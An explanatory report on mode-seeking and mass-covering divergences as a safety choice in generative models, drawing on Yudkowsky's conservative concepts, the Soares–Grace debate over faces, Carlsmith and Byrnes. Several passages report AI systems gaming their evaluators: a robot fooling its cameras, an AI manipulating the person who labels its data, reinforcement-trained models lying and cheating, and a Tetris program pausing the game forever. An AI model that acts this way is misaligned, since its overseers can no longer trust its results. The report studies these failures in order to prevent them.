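# Mode-seeking and mass-covering divergences as a safety choice in generative models

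## Divergences, typical examples and the places where the choice arises

A generative model is a program that trains on existing examples, such as sentences, pictures or speech, and produces new ones. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over everything it could produce, with most of the probability on ordinary sentences or pictures and very little on gibberish. No builder gets this distribution exactly right, so builders use a divergence to measure how wrong it is. A divergence takes two probability distributions and returns a number, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise.

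Divergences differ in which errors they penalise most. Some grow fastest when the model leaves out things that really occur. These are called mass-covering, because a model that minimises one tends to spread its probability widely. Others grow fastest when the model produces things that hardly ever occur. These are called mode-seeking, because the model can reach a low divergence by covering only a few modes, or peaks, of the distribution. The difference matters for safety because developers now optimise models against automatic scores, and strange outputs sometimes score higher than good ones. How easily a model can reach those outputs depends partly on which divergence is used to keep it close to ordinary data.

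### Sampling and searching

Let p be the reference distribution, which the model should resemble. It may be the distribution a dataset was drawn from, or that of an earlier model the builders trust. Let q be the model's own distribution. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives non-zero probability.

People want to sample from a generative model, fit it to data, and look up the probability it gives to a particular outcome (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016, *f-GAN*). The image generators in that paper are easy to sample from but don't provide probabilities. Language models allow both sampling and looking up probabilities, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole text is the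 product of these probabilities. To sample a text, one draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The result is an exact draw from the model's distribution q.

One can also search a model for the outcome with the highest score. The score may be the model's own probability or a rating from a second model trained to predict human judgements. Greedy decoding is a crude search that takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search gets closer to the most probable text overall by keeping several partial texts at each step. Unlike sampling, which returns outcomes about as often as they occur under q, search returns an outcome with an extreme score.

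A biased coin shows how different the most likely sample can be from a typical one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and is flipped 100 times. The most likely sequence is all heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. Its probability is 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10^-23, so a machine generating a billion sequences a second would take around half a million years, on average, to produce it once. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has probability 0.6^60 × 0.4^40, or about 5.9 × 10^-30, which is eleven million times smaller. But there are roughly 1.4 × 10^28 such sequences and only one with all heads. Exactly 60 heads therefore comes up about 8% of the time, and about 97% of samples have between 50 and 70 heads.

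A typical example is an outcome like those that sampling from the reference usually gives. For this coin, that means a mixed sequence with about 60 heads. Information theory has a stricter definition. It defines the typical set as the outcomes whose negative log-probability per step is close to the entropy, its average over samples. The coin's entropy is 0.97 bits per flip. The all-heads sequence has a negative log-probability of only 0.74 bits per flip, so it is too probable to be in the typical set.

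The same is true of text. If the leading word has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, a sampler picks the leading word all ten times in only about one run in 2,900. Aboulalaâ adds that nobody writing open-ended text would want that run, because human writing sits in the typical set and a search for the most probable text tends to produce something flat or repetitive. He also says that beam search works very well for translation and speech recognition, where the input largely fixes the output. The most probable outcome is therefore sometimes the right thing to ask for, but it is a poor guide to what the reference usually produces when there are many acceptable answers.

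### KL divergence in its two directions

The most common divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It averages the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, and there are two versions because either distribution can supply the average:

Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

The sums run over all outcomes x and are replaced by integrals for continuous quantities. All logarithms are natural. Forward KL is an average over what the reference produces, and reverse KL is an average over what the generator produces.

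Two outcomes, A and B, are enough to show that the versions differ. Let the reference produce each half the time, and let the generator produce A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Then

KL(p‖q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

KL(q‖p) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If the generator's probabilities shift further, to 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B, forward KL rises to 1.61 and reverse KL only to 0.64. If the generator never produces B, forward KL is infinite, while reverse KL is only log 2, about 0.69. If the two distributions are swapped, so that the reference produces only A and the generator splits evenly between A and B, forward KL is 0.69 and reverse KL is infinite.

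Forward KL is infinite whenever the generator gives zero probability to something to which the reference gives positive probability. Reverse KL is infinite whenever the generator gives any probability to something outside the reference's support. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, describes the first error as a false negative and the second as a false positive.

Which error is worse depends on the application. In *Sequentially fitting "inclusive" trees for inference in noisy-OR networks*, Frey, Patrascu and colleagues considered medical diagnosis, where p is the distribution over diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms and q is a simpler approximation. A false negative there means concluding that a disease is absent when the patient has it, so they argued for minimising KL(p‖q). But someone who mainly fears that a generator will produce what a trusted reference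 never would has reason to consider reverse KL. Minka concluded that no approximation is inherently better, since the choice depends on which properties of p one wants to preserve.

The infinities offer less protection than they seem to. Aboulalaâ points out that the softmax, the last layer of a language model, gives every token a strictly positive probability. A reference of this kind has full support, so no output receives an infinite penalty. The logarithm then keeps the penalty for even a very unlikely output fairly small. If the reference gives an output a probability of 10^-12 and the generator raises it to 0.1, that output adds 0.1 × log(10^11), or about 2.5, to the reverse KL.

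### The wider family of f-divergences

Both directions of KL belong to a larger family. For each outcome, take the density ratio t = q(x)/p(x), which is how many times likelier the generator makes that outcome than the reference does. An f-divergence averages some function f of this ratio over the reference:

D = Σ p(x) f( q(x) / p(x) )

The function f must be convex, meaning that it curves upwards or runs straight, and f(1) must be zero. These conditions make D behave like a measure of error. The average of t over the reference is Σ q(x), which is 1. Because f is convex, the average of f(t) is at least f of the average, which is f(1) = 0, so D is never negative.

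Choosing f(t) = −log t gives forward KL, and f(t) = t log t gives reverse KL. In the second case, the extra factor t turns p(x) into q(x), so the average is over the generator instead of the reference. The table lists these and three other common choices. Its last two columns give the penalty in D for each unit of reference probability that the generator misses completely, and for each unit of generator probability that falls where the reference has none.

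| Divergence | f(t), with t = q/p | Cost of missing an outcome | Cost of an outcome outside the reference's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | infinite | 0 |
| Reverse KL | t log t | 0 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 1 | infinite |
| Total variation | ½ · abs(t − 1) | ½ | ½ |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ [ t log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)) ] | ½ log 2 | ½ log 2 |

The formula needs an extra term for the last column, since t has no finite value where p(x) is zero. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) adds the generator's total probability on such outcomes, multiplied by the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. Its definition of Jensen–Shannon omits the factor ½, which doubles the value but does not move the minimum.

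An error with a zero in the table can still increase the divergence indirectly, because probability missing from one outcome has to be added to others. In the earlier example, where the generator produced only A, the missing B contributed nothing to the reverse KL. The whole 0.69 came from A, which the generator made twice as likely as it should have been.

Total variation and Jensen–Shannon are bounded for both kinds of error, by 1 and log 2 respectively. Jensen–Shannon is bounded because it compares p and q each with their average, which is positive wherever either of them is. Chi-squared is infinite in the same place as reverse KL but grows much faster with t. At t = 100, t log t is about 460 and (t − 1)² is 9,801, which is why some researchers use chi-squared as a stricter penalty.

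The choice of divergence doesn't matter if the generator can equal the reference exactly and training gets it there, because every divergence in the table is then zero. Go and colleagues make this point and give the exceptions. When no setting of the generator's parameters reproduces p, different divergences have their minima at different places. They can also differ in how easily gradient descent, the usual training method, finds a good minimum. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) apply the same caveat to the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering". In their illustrations, a single bell curve fitted to a more complicated distribution shows the textbook behaviours, while a flexible model comes close to the whole distribution under either direction of KL.

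### What the names mean

From here on, p is the reference and q the generator, forward KL is KL(p‖q), and reverse KL is KL(q‖p). GX-Chen and colleagues use the same convention, which they take from a textbook by Kevin Murphy. Other writers differ in the letters they use and in which distribution they treat as fixed, which determines which direction is "forward".

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, a paper on image generators, write q for the target and p for the model, so they write forward KL as KL(q‖p), which would mean reverse KL in this report's notation. Nowozin and colleagues use the same letters as this report but invert the ratio to p/q, so in their table u log u belongs to forward KL and −log u to reverse KL. The table also has a mistake in its chi-squared entry, where the formula divides by p but the function beside it gives the version that divides by q. Converting between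 the two ratios means replacing f(t) with t f(1/t), which changes −log t into t log t.

Forward KL and reverse KL also have older names, inclusive and exclusive. Minka took these terms from Frey and colleagues and applied them to the alpha-divergences, a one-parameter family that includes both directions of KL. Aboulalaâ refers readers to Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) for a graphical account of the contrast. In Minka's version, alpha = 1 gives forward KL and the limit at 0 gives reverse KL, but *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite convention.

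### Where builders choose a divergence

Builders choose a divergence, knowingly or by default, when they set the training loss or sampling rule, steer the model towards some kind of output, or set the penalty used while optimising a score.

The training loss is the quantity that training reduces. For a language model it is usually the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the training text, and minimising it is the statistician's method of maximum likelihood. Aboulalaâ shows the link to KL by expanding the definition. For N training examples with empirical distribution p̂,

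KL(p̂‖q) = −H(p̂) − (1/N) Σ log q(xᵢ)

where H(p̂) is the entropy of the data. That term does not depend on the model, so maximum likelihood and minimising forward KL to the data are the same thing. Someone who trains a language model in the standard way has chosen forward KL even if the word "divergence" never came up. Other losses are available. The original generative adversarial networks, in which a second network tries to tell generated images from real ones, approximately minimise Jensen–Shannon, and Nowozin and colleagues showed how to do the same for any f-divergence.

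The choice is even less visible at the sampling stage. Deployed chat systems mostly do not sample from the model as trained. According to Aboulalaâ, the norm in 2026 is to adjust the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and to truncate, which removes unlikely tokens before drawing. Developers do not minimise a divergence when they do this, but the resulting distribution still differs from the original. Truncation gives zero probability to some outputs the original model could produce, which makes the forward KL infinite but not the reverse KL.

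Steering makes a model produce one kind of output. A simple form is filtering, which samples from a trusted model and keeps only the outputs that pass a test, such as containing no swear words. Go and colleagues describe the result as the distribution that always passes the test while departing as little as possible from the original model, as measured by KL(filtered‖original), a reverse KL with the original model as reference. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, usually go beyond filtering and use guidance, which exaggerates the difference that a class or prompt makes.

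The last point is optimisation against a score. The builder has a function r(x) that rates outputs, often a stand-in for human approval, and adjusts the generator to raise

(average of r(x) over samples from q) − β D

where D is a divergence between the generator and the trusted reference, and β sets how heavily drift counts. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turns a raw language model into an assistant. D is most often reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some researchers have deliberately used forward KL, and that the designers of GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, may have ended up estimating forward KL when they meant reverse. Some developers set β to zero, as Kruszewski and colleagues record, and then no divergence from the reference enters the objective at all.

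Researchers disagree about how much the direction matters at this last point. Kruszewski and colleagues blame reverse KL for the narrow range of answers that language models give after such training. Li and colleagues similarly attribute the exploitation of flawed scores in image generators to mode-seeking objectives. GX-Chen and colleagues find that whether a generator keeps its range depends mainly on the size of β and on how differences in score compare with differences in probability under the reference, and only secondarily on the direction of the penalty.

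## Deciding what to ask for: a typical example or the highest-scoring one

Before choosing a divergence, a builder has to decide whether to ask the generator for an ordinary example of something, such as a face or a burrito, or for whatever scores highest on a test for faces or burritos. The two requests can give different results when a program searches hard for the highest score. Ordinary faces pass the test, but if the test was learned from a limited set of examples, something nobody thought of may score higher.

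A low error rate gives little protection when someone searches for the highest-scoring sample. Suppose a generator produces a dangerous output once in a million samples, and the test scores it above everything else. Someone who draws a single sample has a one-in-a-million chance of getting it. Someone who draws 1,000 samples and keeps the top scorer has a chance of about 0.1%. With the same generator and test, drawing ten million samples raises the chance to 99.995%.

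### Concepts that admit as little as possible

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a partial remedy in the Arbital page *Conservative concept boundary*. He wants an AI to learn conservative concepts, which are simple rules that cover the known positive examples and admit as little else as possible.

He illustrates it with a guessing game. Someone has a set of numbers in mind and confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. Several rules fit these answers:

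| Rule | How many numbers it admits | Largest number it admits |
|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | infinitely many | no limit |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 19 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 19 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 19 |

"Odd numbers" is the simplest rule, but it also includes −1 and 9^999, which have little in common with the examples besides being odd. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is simple and conservative, and the rule about primes is slightly more complicated and more conservative. The bare list is the most conservative, but Yudkowsky does not count it as simple, and a generator limited to it could produce nothing new. One reader objected that with so few examples the list is hardly more complex than the rule about primes, since a learner would first need a definition of "prime". The objection is fair, but it weakens with more examples, because the list gets longer while the definition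 stays the same length.

KL divergence treats the possible mistakes here very unequally. Suppose the person was thinking of the primes from 3 to 19, and the reference draws evenly from those seven numbers. A generator that draws evenly from the nine odd numbers has a forward KL of log(9/7), only about 0.25, but its reverse KL is infinite because it can produce 9 and 15. A generator that draws evenly from the four known examples has a reverse KL of log(7/4), about 0.56, and an infinite forward KL. Conservatism resembles reverse KL in penalizing unwanted extras, although a divergence describes a whole distribution and a search picks a single outcome.

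Yudkowsky illustrates such a search with an early proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of the outcomes it should bring about. The simplest concept that separates smiling faces from everything else in the training data may also include tiny molecular smiley faces. The same amount of matter can make far more of these than complete human faces, so an AI maximizing the number of smiles would make the tiny ones. A conservative concept might include only smiles on the faces of people feeling pleasure.

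The burrito problem is a more modest version. An AI must make a real burrito that is safe to eat, after seeing five burritos and five other things. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, that rule may not exclude poison. The builder could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the AI might still accept ricin, and after an example with ricin it might accept radioactive iodine. Conservatism tries to avoid the need to rule out poisons one at a time. None of the five good burritos was poisonous, so a rule that stays close to them should exclude poisons the builder never considered, while still allowing burritos that are not exact copies.

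### Causes and appearances

A poisoned burrito can look identical to a safe one in a photograph, so a concept of burrito photographs cannot exclude it, however narrow the concept is. Yudkowsky therefore wants the AI to draw the concept's boundary around the causes of its sensory data, as far as it can model them, instead of around the data.

A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a list of research problems about AI systems that carry out limited jobs, described a robot that made this kind of mistake. The story came from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. As the commenter remembered it, researchers demonstrated putting a block into a slot, trained the robot to recognise success, and then trained it to do whatever it would recognise as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where the cameras showed it as being inside. The commenter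 thought that adding data on the robot's joint positions had fixed the problem.

That fix worked because the researchers knew what the cameras were missing. In a harder case on the same Arbital page, one user waves strawberries and other objects in front of a webcam, and a second user presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. "Strawberries" fits the training data, but so does "events that make the second user press the button", and an AI that learned the second concept could satisfy it by manipulating that user. Yudkowsky suggests forcing the learned concept to be a direct relation between the object and the button that doesn't go through the user. He doesn't give a method for finding the right parts of the AI's model to connect.

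If a generator's burrito photographs follow exactly the same distribution as the reference photographs, every divergence between the two distributions is zero, whatever the burritos contain. Staying close to ordinary outputs therefore helps only with differences that show up in the outputs.

### Conservative planning

An AI can also make an ordinary object in an unusual way. A conservative planner chooses methods that resemble the usual ones, or steps that people have already approved. To make a burrito, it buys ingredients and cooks them instead of building molecular machinery to assemble one. In a video game where it has watched players run about, the planner walks to move a box, even if it can fly.

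Yudkowsky sees this as a second line of defence. Suppose the builders tell an AI to paint cars pink while keeping its other effects small, but their measure of "small" has a loophole that permits turning all available matter into pink cars. Exploiting the loophole would still require steps such as taking stars apart for materials, which no conservative planner would take automatically. The AI could instead flag unusual steps and ask a person about them, so that it can still use an unusual method when that method is better.

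A conservative planner can still produce a bad result. Yudkowsky imagines one whose goal is to produce smiles, and it gives people heroin because heroin is an existing drug known to cause smiles. He claims only that this outcome is closer to what people wanted than molecular smiley faces.

Yudkowsky also warns that conservatism may fail under strong optimisation, which it is meant to withstand. Many things still fit a narrow concept, and a powerful optimiser searches all of them for the one that scores highest on some other criterion. If a dangerous object meets the definition of a burrito and is the cheapest thing that does, an AI looking for the cheapest burrito will choose it. The definition of "conservative" can also have loopholes. He thinks the idea might be simple enough to have none, but does not assume so.

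He suggests two further precautions and finds a difficulty in each. The first is to flag unusual steps for approval, which depends on a person judging them correctly. The second is a stricter definition, under which an object no longer counts as conservative if it is the only one in the concept with the special property the optimiser was looking for. But every object the AI plans to make is special in at least one way, namely that the AI planned it, so the definition may exclude everything.

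### Whether conservatism needs methods of its own

A reader of *Conservative concept boundary* asked whether the idea was simply a classifier that avoids false positives while staying simple. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is meant to avoid false positives, and that the difficulty lies in training data that is ambiguous in ways the builder does not know about. Another commenter on the Arbital page wrote the reader's version out as a loss:

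loss = 100(1 − λ) × (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false negative rate) + λ × (complexity)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much simplicity counts. A false positive costs a hundred times as much as a false negative.

The number game shows why this is not enough. "Odd numbers" classifies all seven training examples correctly, so its false positive rate is zero, even when multiplied by a hundred. The complexity term then determines the choice, and "odd numbers" is simpler than every narrower rule. A heavy penalty on false positives works only when the data contains examples of them, and the burrito problem is about poisons that are not in the data. To produce a conservative concept, the loss would need another term that penalises everything the rule admits, including unlabelled examples.

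One commenter suggested also borrowing adversarial training from machine learning, which adds deliberately misleading inputs to the training data and may produce narrower boundaries. Another thought the most distinctive part of the proposal was detecting ambiguity, and compared it to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, where a program must either answer accurately or output "I don't know". Yudkowsky treats ambiguity as a separate problem. His example is a set of photographs in which camouflaged tanks always appear on sunny days and empty forests on cloudy ones. A conservative learner would accept only tanks in sunshine, while a learner that detected the ambiguity would ask whether the user meant tanks or sunshine.

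Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI alignment, made a stronger objection in a comment on Arbital. He considered it hopeless to expect an AI to extend "burrito" to new cases as people intended, and contrasted this with defining a burrito as whatever some judging process would accept. Under that definition, an AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can earn a high reward by using it to make things the judge will surely accept. Ordinary training should then produce cautious behaviour without special work on conservative concepts.

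Christiano's argument depends on how good the judge is. In the discussion, a sceptic asked whether he was assuming a machine that nobody could tamper with and no unknown poison could fool. Christiano accepted that building a good enough judge would mean solving several large research problems, but thought it possible. For example, if the judge checks only 1% of the burritos, it can use fifty times as much computation on each check as the AI used to make the burrito, and still use only half as much overall. He also wanted the judge to inspect plans before the AI carried them out. The AI would still be searching for loopholes, and the judge would have to defend against them.

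A related suggestion in the comments was to give the AI a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and have it produce the object most likely to be one. The reply objected that if the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale, the AI may raise the probability by going ever further in the direction that separates fresh from stale, past any burrito that exists. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, has this property. It calculates the probability of a positive label as 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is a weighted sum of the object's measured features. An ordinary fresh burrito with s = 3 gets a probability of 0.953, and a bizarre object with s = 10 gets 0.99995. The probability is highest for objects far from the boundary on the positive side, which may also be far from every example.

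### The dispute over faces

The same disagreement arose over image generators. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) questioned Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile, meaning that an AI that learned all but one piece of them would bring about a worthless future. She argued that one could equally call faces fragile, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, yet programs trained on photographs of faces generate faces with noses.

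Nate Soares, who later wrote a book on AI risk with Yudkowsky, was unimpressed: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He agreed that an AI can work out what a face is, but argued that asking it for the "faciest possible thing" would produce something that does not look much like a human face.

Commenters disagreed about what that request means. One took it to mean the most probable output of a face generator, which turns a list of random numbers, called a latent, into an image. The numbers come from bell curves centred on zero, so the most probable latent is all zeros. The commenter entered that latent into StyleGAN2-ADA and got an ordinary face. Another commenter pointed out that the most probable latent doesn't necessarily produce the most probable image, since many latents may lead to similar images.

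The all-zero latent is untypical, like the run of 100 heads from the biased coin. Latents often consist of 512 random numbers, and almost every draw of that size lies about √512, or 22.6, from the centre. An ordinary face at the centre is therefore evidence that the generator works well at a point that random draws almost never come near. It does not show what a search for the highest score would find, because the experiment used no scorer.

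A commenter defending Soares replied that the scorer is what matters, because people who want an excellent essay want the one that scores highest on their measure of quality, not the most probable one. The commenter argued that planning works the same way, since an AI uses a measure of how good future states are to steer towards the best of them. The measure must therefore stay accurate when the AI searches for the highest-scoring states, which the commenter thought far harder to achieve than learning what typical states look like.

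Bayes' rule shows that the scorer can prefer strange images even if it makes no mistakes. Suppose images come equally often from a collection of faces and a collection of other pictures. The ideal scorer rates an image x by its odds of being a face:

odds = p(x | face) / p(x | not a face)

Suppose an ordinary portrait has probability 10^-6 in the face collection and 10^-9 in the other, for odds of a thousand to one. A weird image has probabilities 10^-15 and 10^-24, for odds of a billion to one. The weird image scores higher, even though sampling from the face collection would produce the portrait a billion times as often. This happens because the score is a ratio, which can be enormous even when both probabilities are tiny.

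A critic of Soares accepted that maximising a classifier's score gives bad pictures. The critic cited DeepDream, a program that altered images to strengthen a classifier's response and filled them with grotesque shapes. Diffusion models instead combine a model of realistic images with a second signal about what the image should show, so the result has to be plausible as well as high-scoring. The critic thought AI planners could likewise draw from plausible futures that also score well. By the same logic, the way to get a good essay is to sample from the distribution of good essays.

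Soares's defender largely agreed that a penalty for straying from realistic images keeps steered images realistic, and that removing it produces nightmarish ones. But the defender objected that the penalty trades quality for typicality. This matters little for faces, because they are common in the training images. The defender predicted that if someone trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces and then used a classifier to steer it towards faces, normal-looking faces would be very hard or impossible to get. Good futures may be similarly missing from the data, since most of them would look strange today, and a planner that must stay close to past plans cannot do anything very new.

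The critic answered that people manage to plan for strange futures, and that a planner could retrain its model on its own simulated plans, gradually widening what counts as plausible. This would loosen the limit on new plans, but it would also change the reference, so the old examples would offer less protection against odd plans that score well.

The argument had by then moved from faces to optimisation in general. The critic held that more optimisation normally gives better results by the stated objective, and makes them worse only in contrived cases. The defender expected it to make results worse by default, even if a large group of careful people scored every outcome, because an AI optimising for their approval could find it easier to fool them than to do a hard task. Ronny Fernandez, another participant, noted that people recognise faces almost perfectly but make mistakes about which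 futures are good. The success of face generators is therefore weaker evidence about planning, where a scorer trained on human judgements would also learn those mistakes.

A different objection was that sensible agents don't search for the inputs that most strongly trigger their own concepts. When people want friends, their concept of a friend influences which plans they choose, but they don't look for the most extreme example of it. If AI systems come to work like this, they would never look for the image that scores highest as a face. But if developers train them directly to raise a score, the training is itself a search for high-scoring outputs.

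### How much reliability is enough

The dispute does not settle how robust a concept must be if nobody optimises against it to the limit. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith uses image classifiers to argue that it may not have to be perfect. Classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier mislabels something a person would still recognise. But they can be reliable enough for practical use, including on images unlike their training data. He thinks AI systems with strange motivations might be safe in a similar way, if those motivations lead to acceptable behaviour on the inputs they actually receive.

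Carlsmith concedes that if an AI pursues slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force, the result is roughly worthless. He wants developers to build systems that follow instructions safely instead. Such a system would reject any action that breaks an instruction or involves lying. It wouldn't try to minimise the total number of lies, which might justify telling one now to prevent five later. Its rule for rejecting actions only has to be right about the actions available to it, and developers can restrict those actions as well as improve the rule.

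The comparison with classifiers is most convincing when the inputs come from ordinary life. It is weaker when an AI pursuing a goal searches for actions that its rules happen to permit, because that search produces unusual inputs. Carlsmith recognises this tension in systems asked to achieve difficult long-term results. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that the approach could work, but still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives to reject opportunities for power.

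### Imitation and reinforcement learning

How much a system searches depends partly on how it acquired its abilities. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes contrasts imitation with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more reward. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict human text and so acquires human-like behaviour without needing goals. In this report's terms, it learns to sample from a reference.

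Byrnes uses invented figures to illustrate how each stage of training changes a model's chance of producing a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained model might produce it with probability 10^-50. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. The probability doubles about 156 times during pretraining and about 8 times during the later stages. Byrnes concludes that later training mostly chooses among behaviours the model already had. He warns that this may stop being true as developers do more reinforcement learning.

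Byrnes thinks this explains why the language models of the time seemed fairly well behaved. When people in the training text act kindly, they are usually not preparing to betray someone, and a model that imitates them picks up the same sort of kindness. Training on human feedback then selects for behaviour that looks nice, whether the kindness is lasting or a pretence that will end when an opportunity comes. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards any solution the checker accepts, however the model reached it. He cites users' reports that models trained this way lied and cheated more than their predecessors.

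Byrnes worries most about a future kind of AI that learns from reward without imitating human text at all. Its builders would have to write the reward as computer code, and he expects an old problem to return, in which the AI does what the code literally rewards rather than what its builders intended. One game-playing program, for example, paused Tetris indefinitely so that it would never lose. For language models, he describes a tradeoff in which developers gain competence but lose some of the good behaviour that came from imitation. Better training environments and closer supervision should reduce the loss for a given gain in competence, but he does not know whether it can reach zero.

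## Choosing the training loss

Models that imitate existing examples are usually trained by maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising forward KL to the data. The two objectives differ only by the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3, which was trained this way on more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

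For a language model, this loss is a sum over tokens. Each token adds −log of the probability the model assigned to it, which is 0.7 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for 1% and 13.8 for one in a million. The loss is infinite if any training token gets probability zero, so the model must assign some probability to every training example.

When a model gives probability to outputs absent from the data, its forward KL rises only because less probability is left for the real examples. A model that gives 5% of its probability to such outputs and otherwise matches the data has a forward KL of −log 0.95, about 0.05, whether the outputs are slightly odd or dangerous.

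A model can cover every training example without covering the gaps between them. The empirical distribution p̂, which puts all its probability on the N training examples, has a forward KL of zero. But Aboulalaâ points out that it could only repeat its corpus, because any new text has probability zero. Useful models treat similar contexts alike, so what they learn from one example also raises the probability of similar texts, including both good new sentences and ones nobody would write. The loss requires probability at each example, and a smooth model cannot drop sharply to zero between them, so the gaps get probability too.

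Builders can't simply switch to reverse KL, because it requires the reference distribution's probability for whatever the generator produces, and nobody knows how probable an arbitrary sentence is in human writing. Generative adversarial networks avoided this problem for images by using a second network that learns from samples how much likelier an image is under one distribution than the other, though diffusion models have since become a leading method for images. Reverse KL is easier to use when a trusted model can supply the reference probabilities.

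### Fitting one bell curve to two peaks

Suppose half the data come from a bell curve centred on −3 and half from one centred on 3, each with variance 1. The model is a single bell curve with mean m and variance v. Its average loss is

½ log(2πv) + (average of (x − m)²) / (2v)

The best m is the data's mean, 0, and the best v is the data's variance. Each peak has a variance of 1, and the peaks' distance from 0 adds 3² = 9. Forward KL therefore gives N(0, 10), a wide distribution whose most probable output is 0, in the valley between the peaks.

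Reverse KL is lowest very close to one of the original peaks, N(3, 1) or N(−3, 1). The table compares N(3, 1) with the wide curve.

| | Data | N(0, 10) | N(3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL from the data | 0 | 0.46 | 8.3 |
| Reverse KL from the data | 0 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Samples within 1 of zero | 2.3% | 25% | 2.3% |
| Samples more than 6 from zero | 0.13% | 5.8% | 0.13% |
| Samples below zero | 50% | 50% | 0.13% |

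The wide curve puts eleven times as many samples near zero as the data do. About one in 640 of its samples lies more than 10 from zero, compared with roughly one in 800 billion for the data. The narrow curve produces almost no unusual samples, because its density is never more than twice that of the data, but it misses half the data.

### Invented hybrids and missing variety

The same numbers could apply to a program that learns to drive from human demonstrations. Suppose drivers avoid an obstacle by passing about three metres to its left or right. A program that samples from N(0, 10) steers within a metre of the obstacle's centre a quarter of the time. A program that instead learns a single steering position by least squares, which is maximum likelihood with a fixed variance, averages the two safe positions and drives straight at the obstacle every time.

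A language model could make a similar mistake with two medicines, one taken weekly and the other daily, by pairing the first one's name with the second one's schedule. Each half of the sentence would be ordinary, so the error might be hard to notice. Aboulalaâ connects the direction of the KL with hallucination because the direction governs how the fitted model behaves in its tail, among the improbable outputs. Builders usually trim part of that tail when they sample, but it remains in the trained model, where a later optimiser can search it for high scores.

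The program with the narrow curve always passes on the right. It hits the obstacle no more often than the demonstrators do, but it has no alternative if the right side is blocked. Losing variety can also remove a safeguard. Suppose a trusted assistant asks a person for help in 5% of cases. A copy that never asks but otherwise behaves the same has a reverse KL of only 0.05. If instead 5% of the copy's outputs are something the original produces once in a million times, its reverse KL is 0.49. Reverse KL therefore does little to prevent the loss of rare good behaviors, though it guards well against new bad ones.

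### The objection from flexible models

The two-peak example depends on a model that cannot fit the data. With two bell curves instead of one, the model could match the data exactly, and both divergences would be zero. GX-Chen and colleagues made this point with a flexible model that had a separate adjustable probability for each outcome. It came close to its target within 400 training steps under either divergence.

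The choice between forward and reverse KL matters only when the model differs substantially from its reference. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show that a model already close to its reference receives almost the same training updates from either one. For example, if the reference splits evenly between two outcomes and the model gives them probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, both divergences are about 0.0008.

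Forward and reverse KL can produce substantially different models even when they have the same optimum, because training starts far from it. Suppose the data have two equal peaks, near −3 and 3, and a model with two bell curves starts with both near 3. Reverse KL averages over the model's own samples, which almost never land near −3, so training receives almost no signal about the missing peak. Forward KL averages over the data, half of which are near −3. The model may therefore reach the optimum under forward KL but get stuck under reverse KL.

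Real models also remain imperfect after training. Aboulalaâ notes that the true distribution of language generally lies outside the family of distributions a model can represent. As data increases, maximum likelihood approaches the member of that family with the lowest forward KL, not the true distribution. So the objection shows that the one-curve example exaggerates the contrast for large models, but not that the contrast disappears.

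### What remains in large models

Zucchet and Linderman found a way to tell which kind of error remains. They measure the entropy of a model's next-token predictions, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. For a model with a softmax output, they prove that at a minimum of forward KL

entropy of the model = entropy of the reference + KL(p‖q)

where each term is an average over contexts. The proof considers multiplying the final layer's weights by a constant, which sharpens or flattens every prediction at once. At a minimum, a small change of this kind cannot improve the loss, and that condition gives the equation. The bell curves obey the same rule. The wide curve's entropy is 2.57, which is the data's 2.11 plus the forward KL of 0.46.

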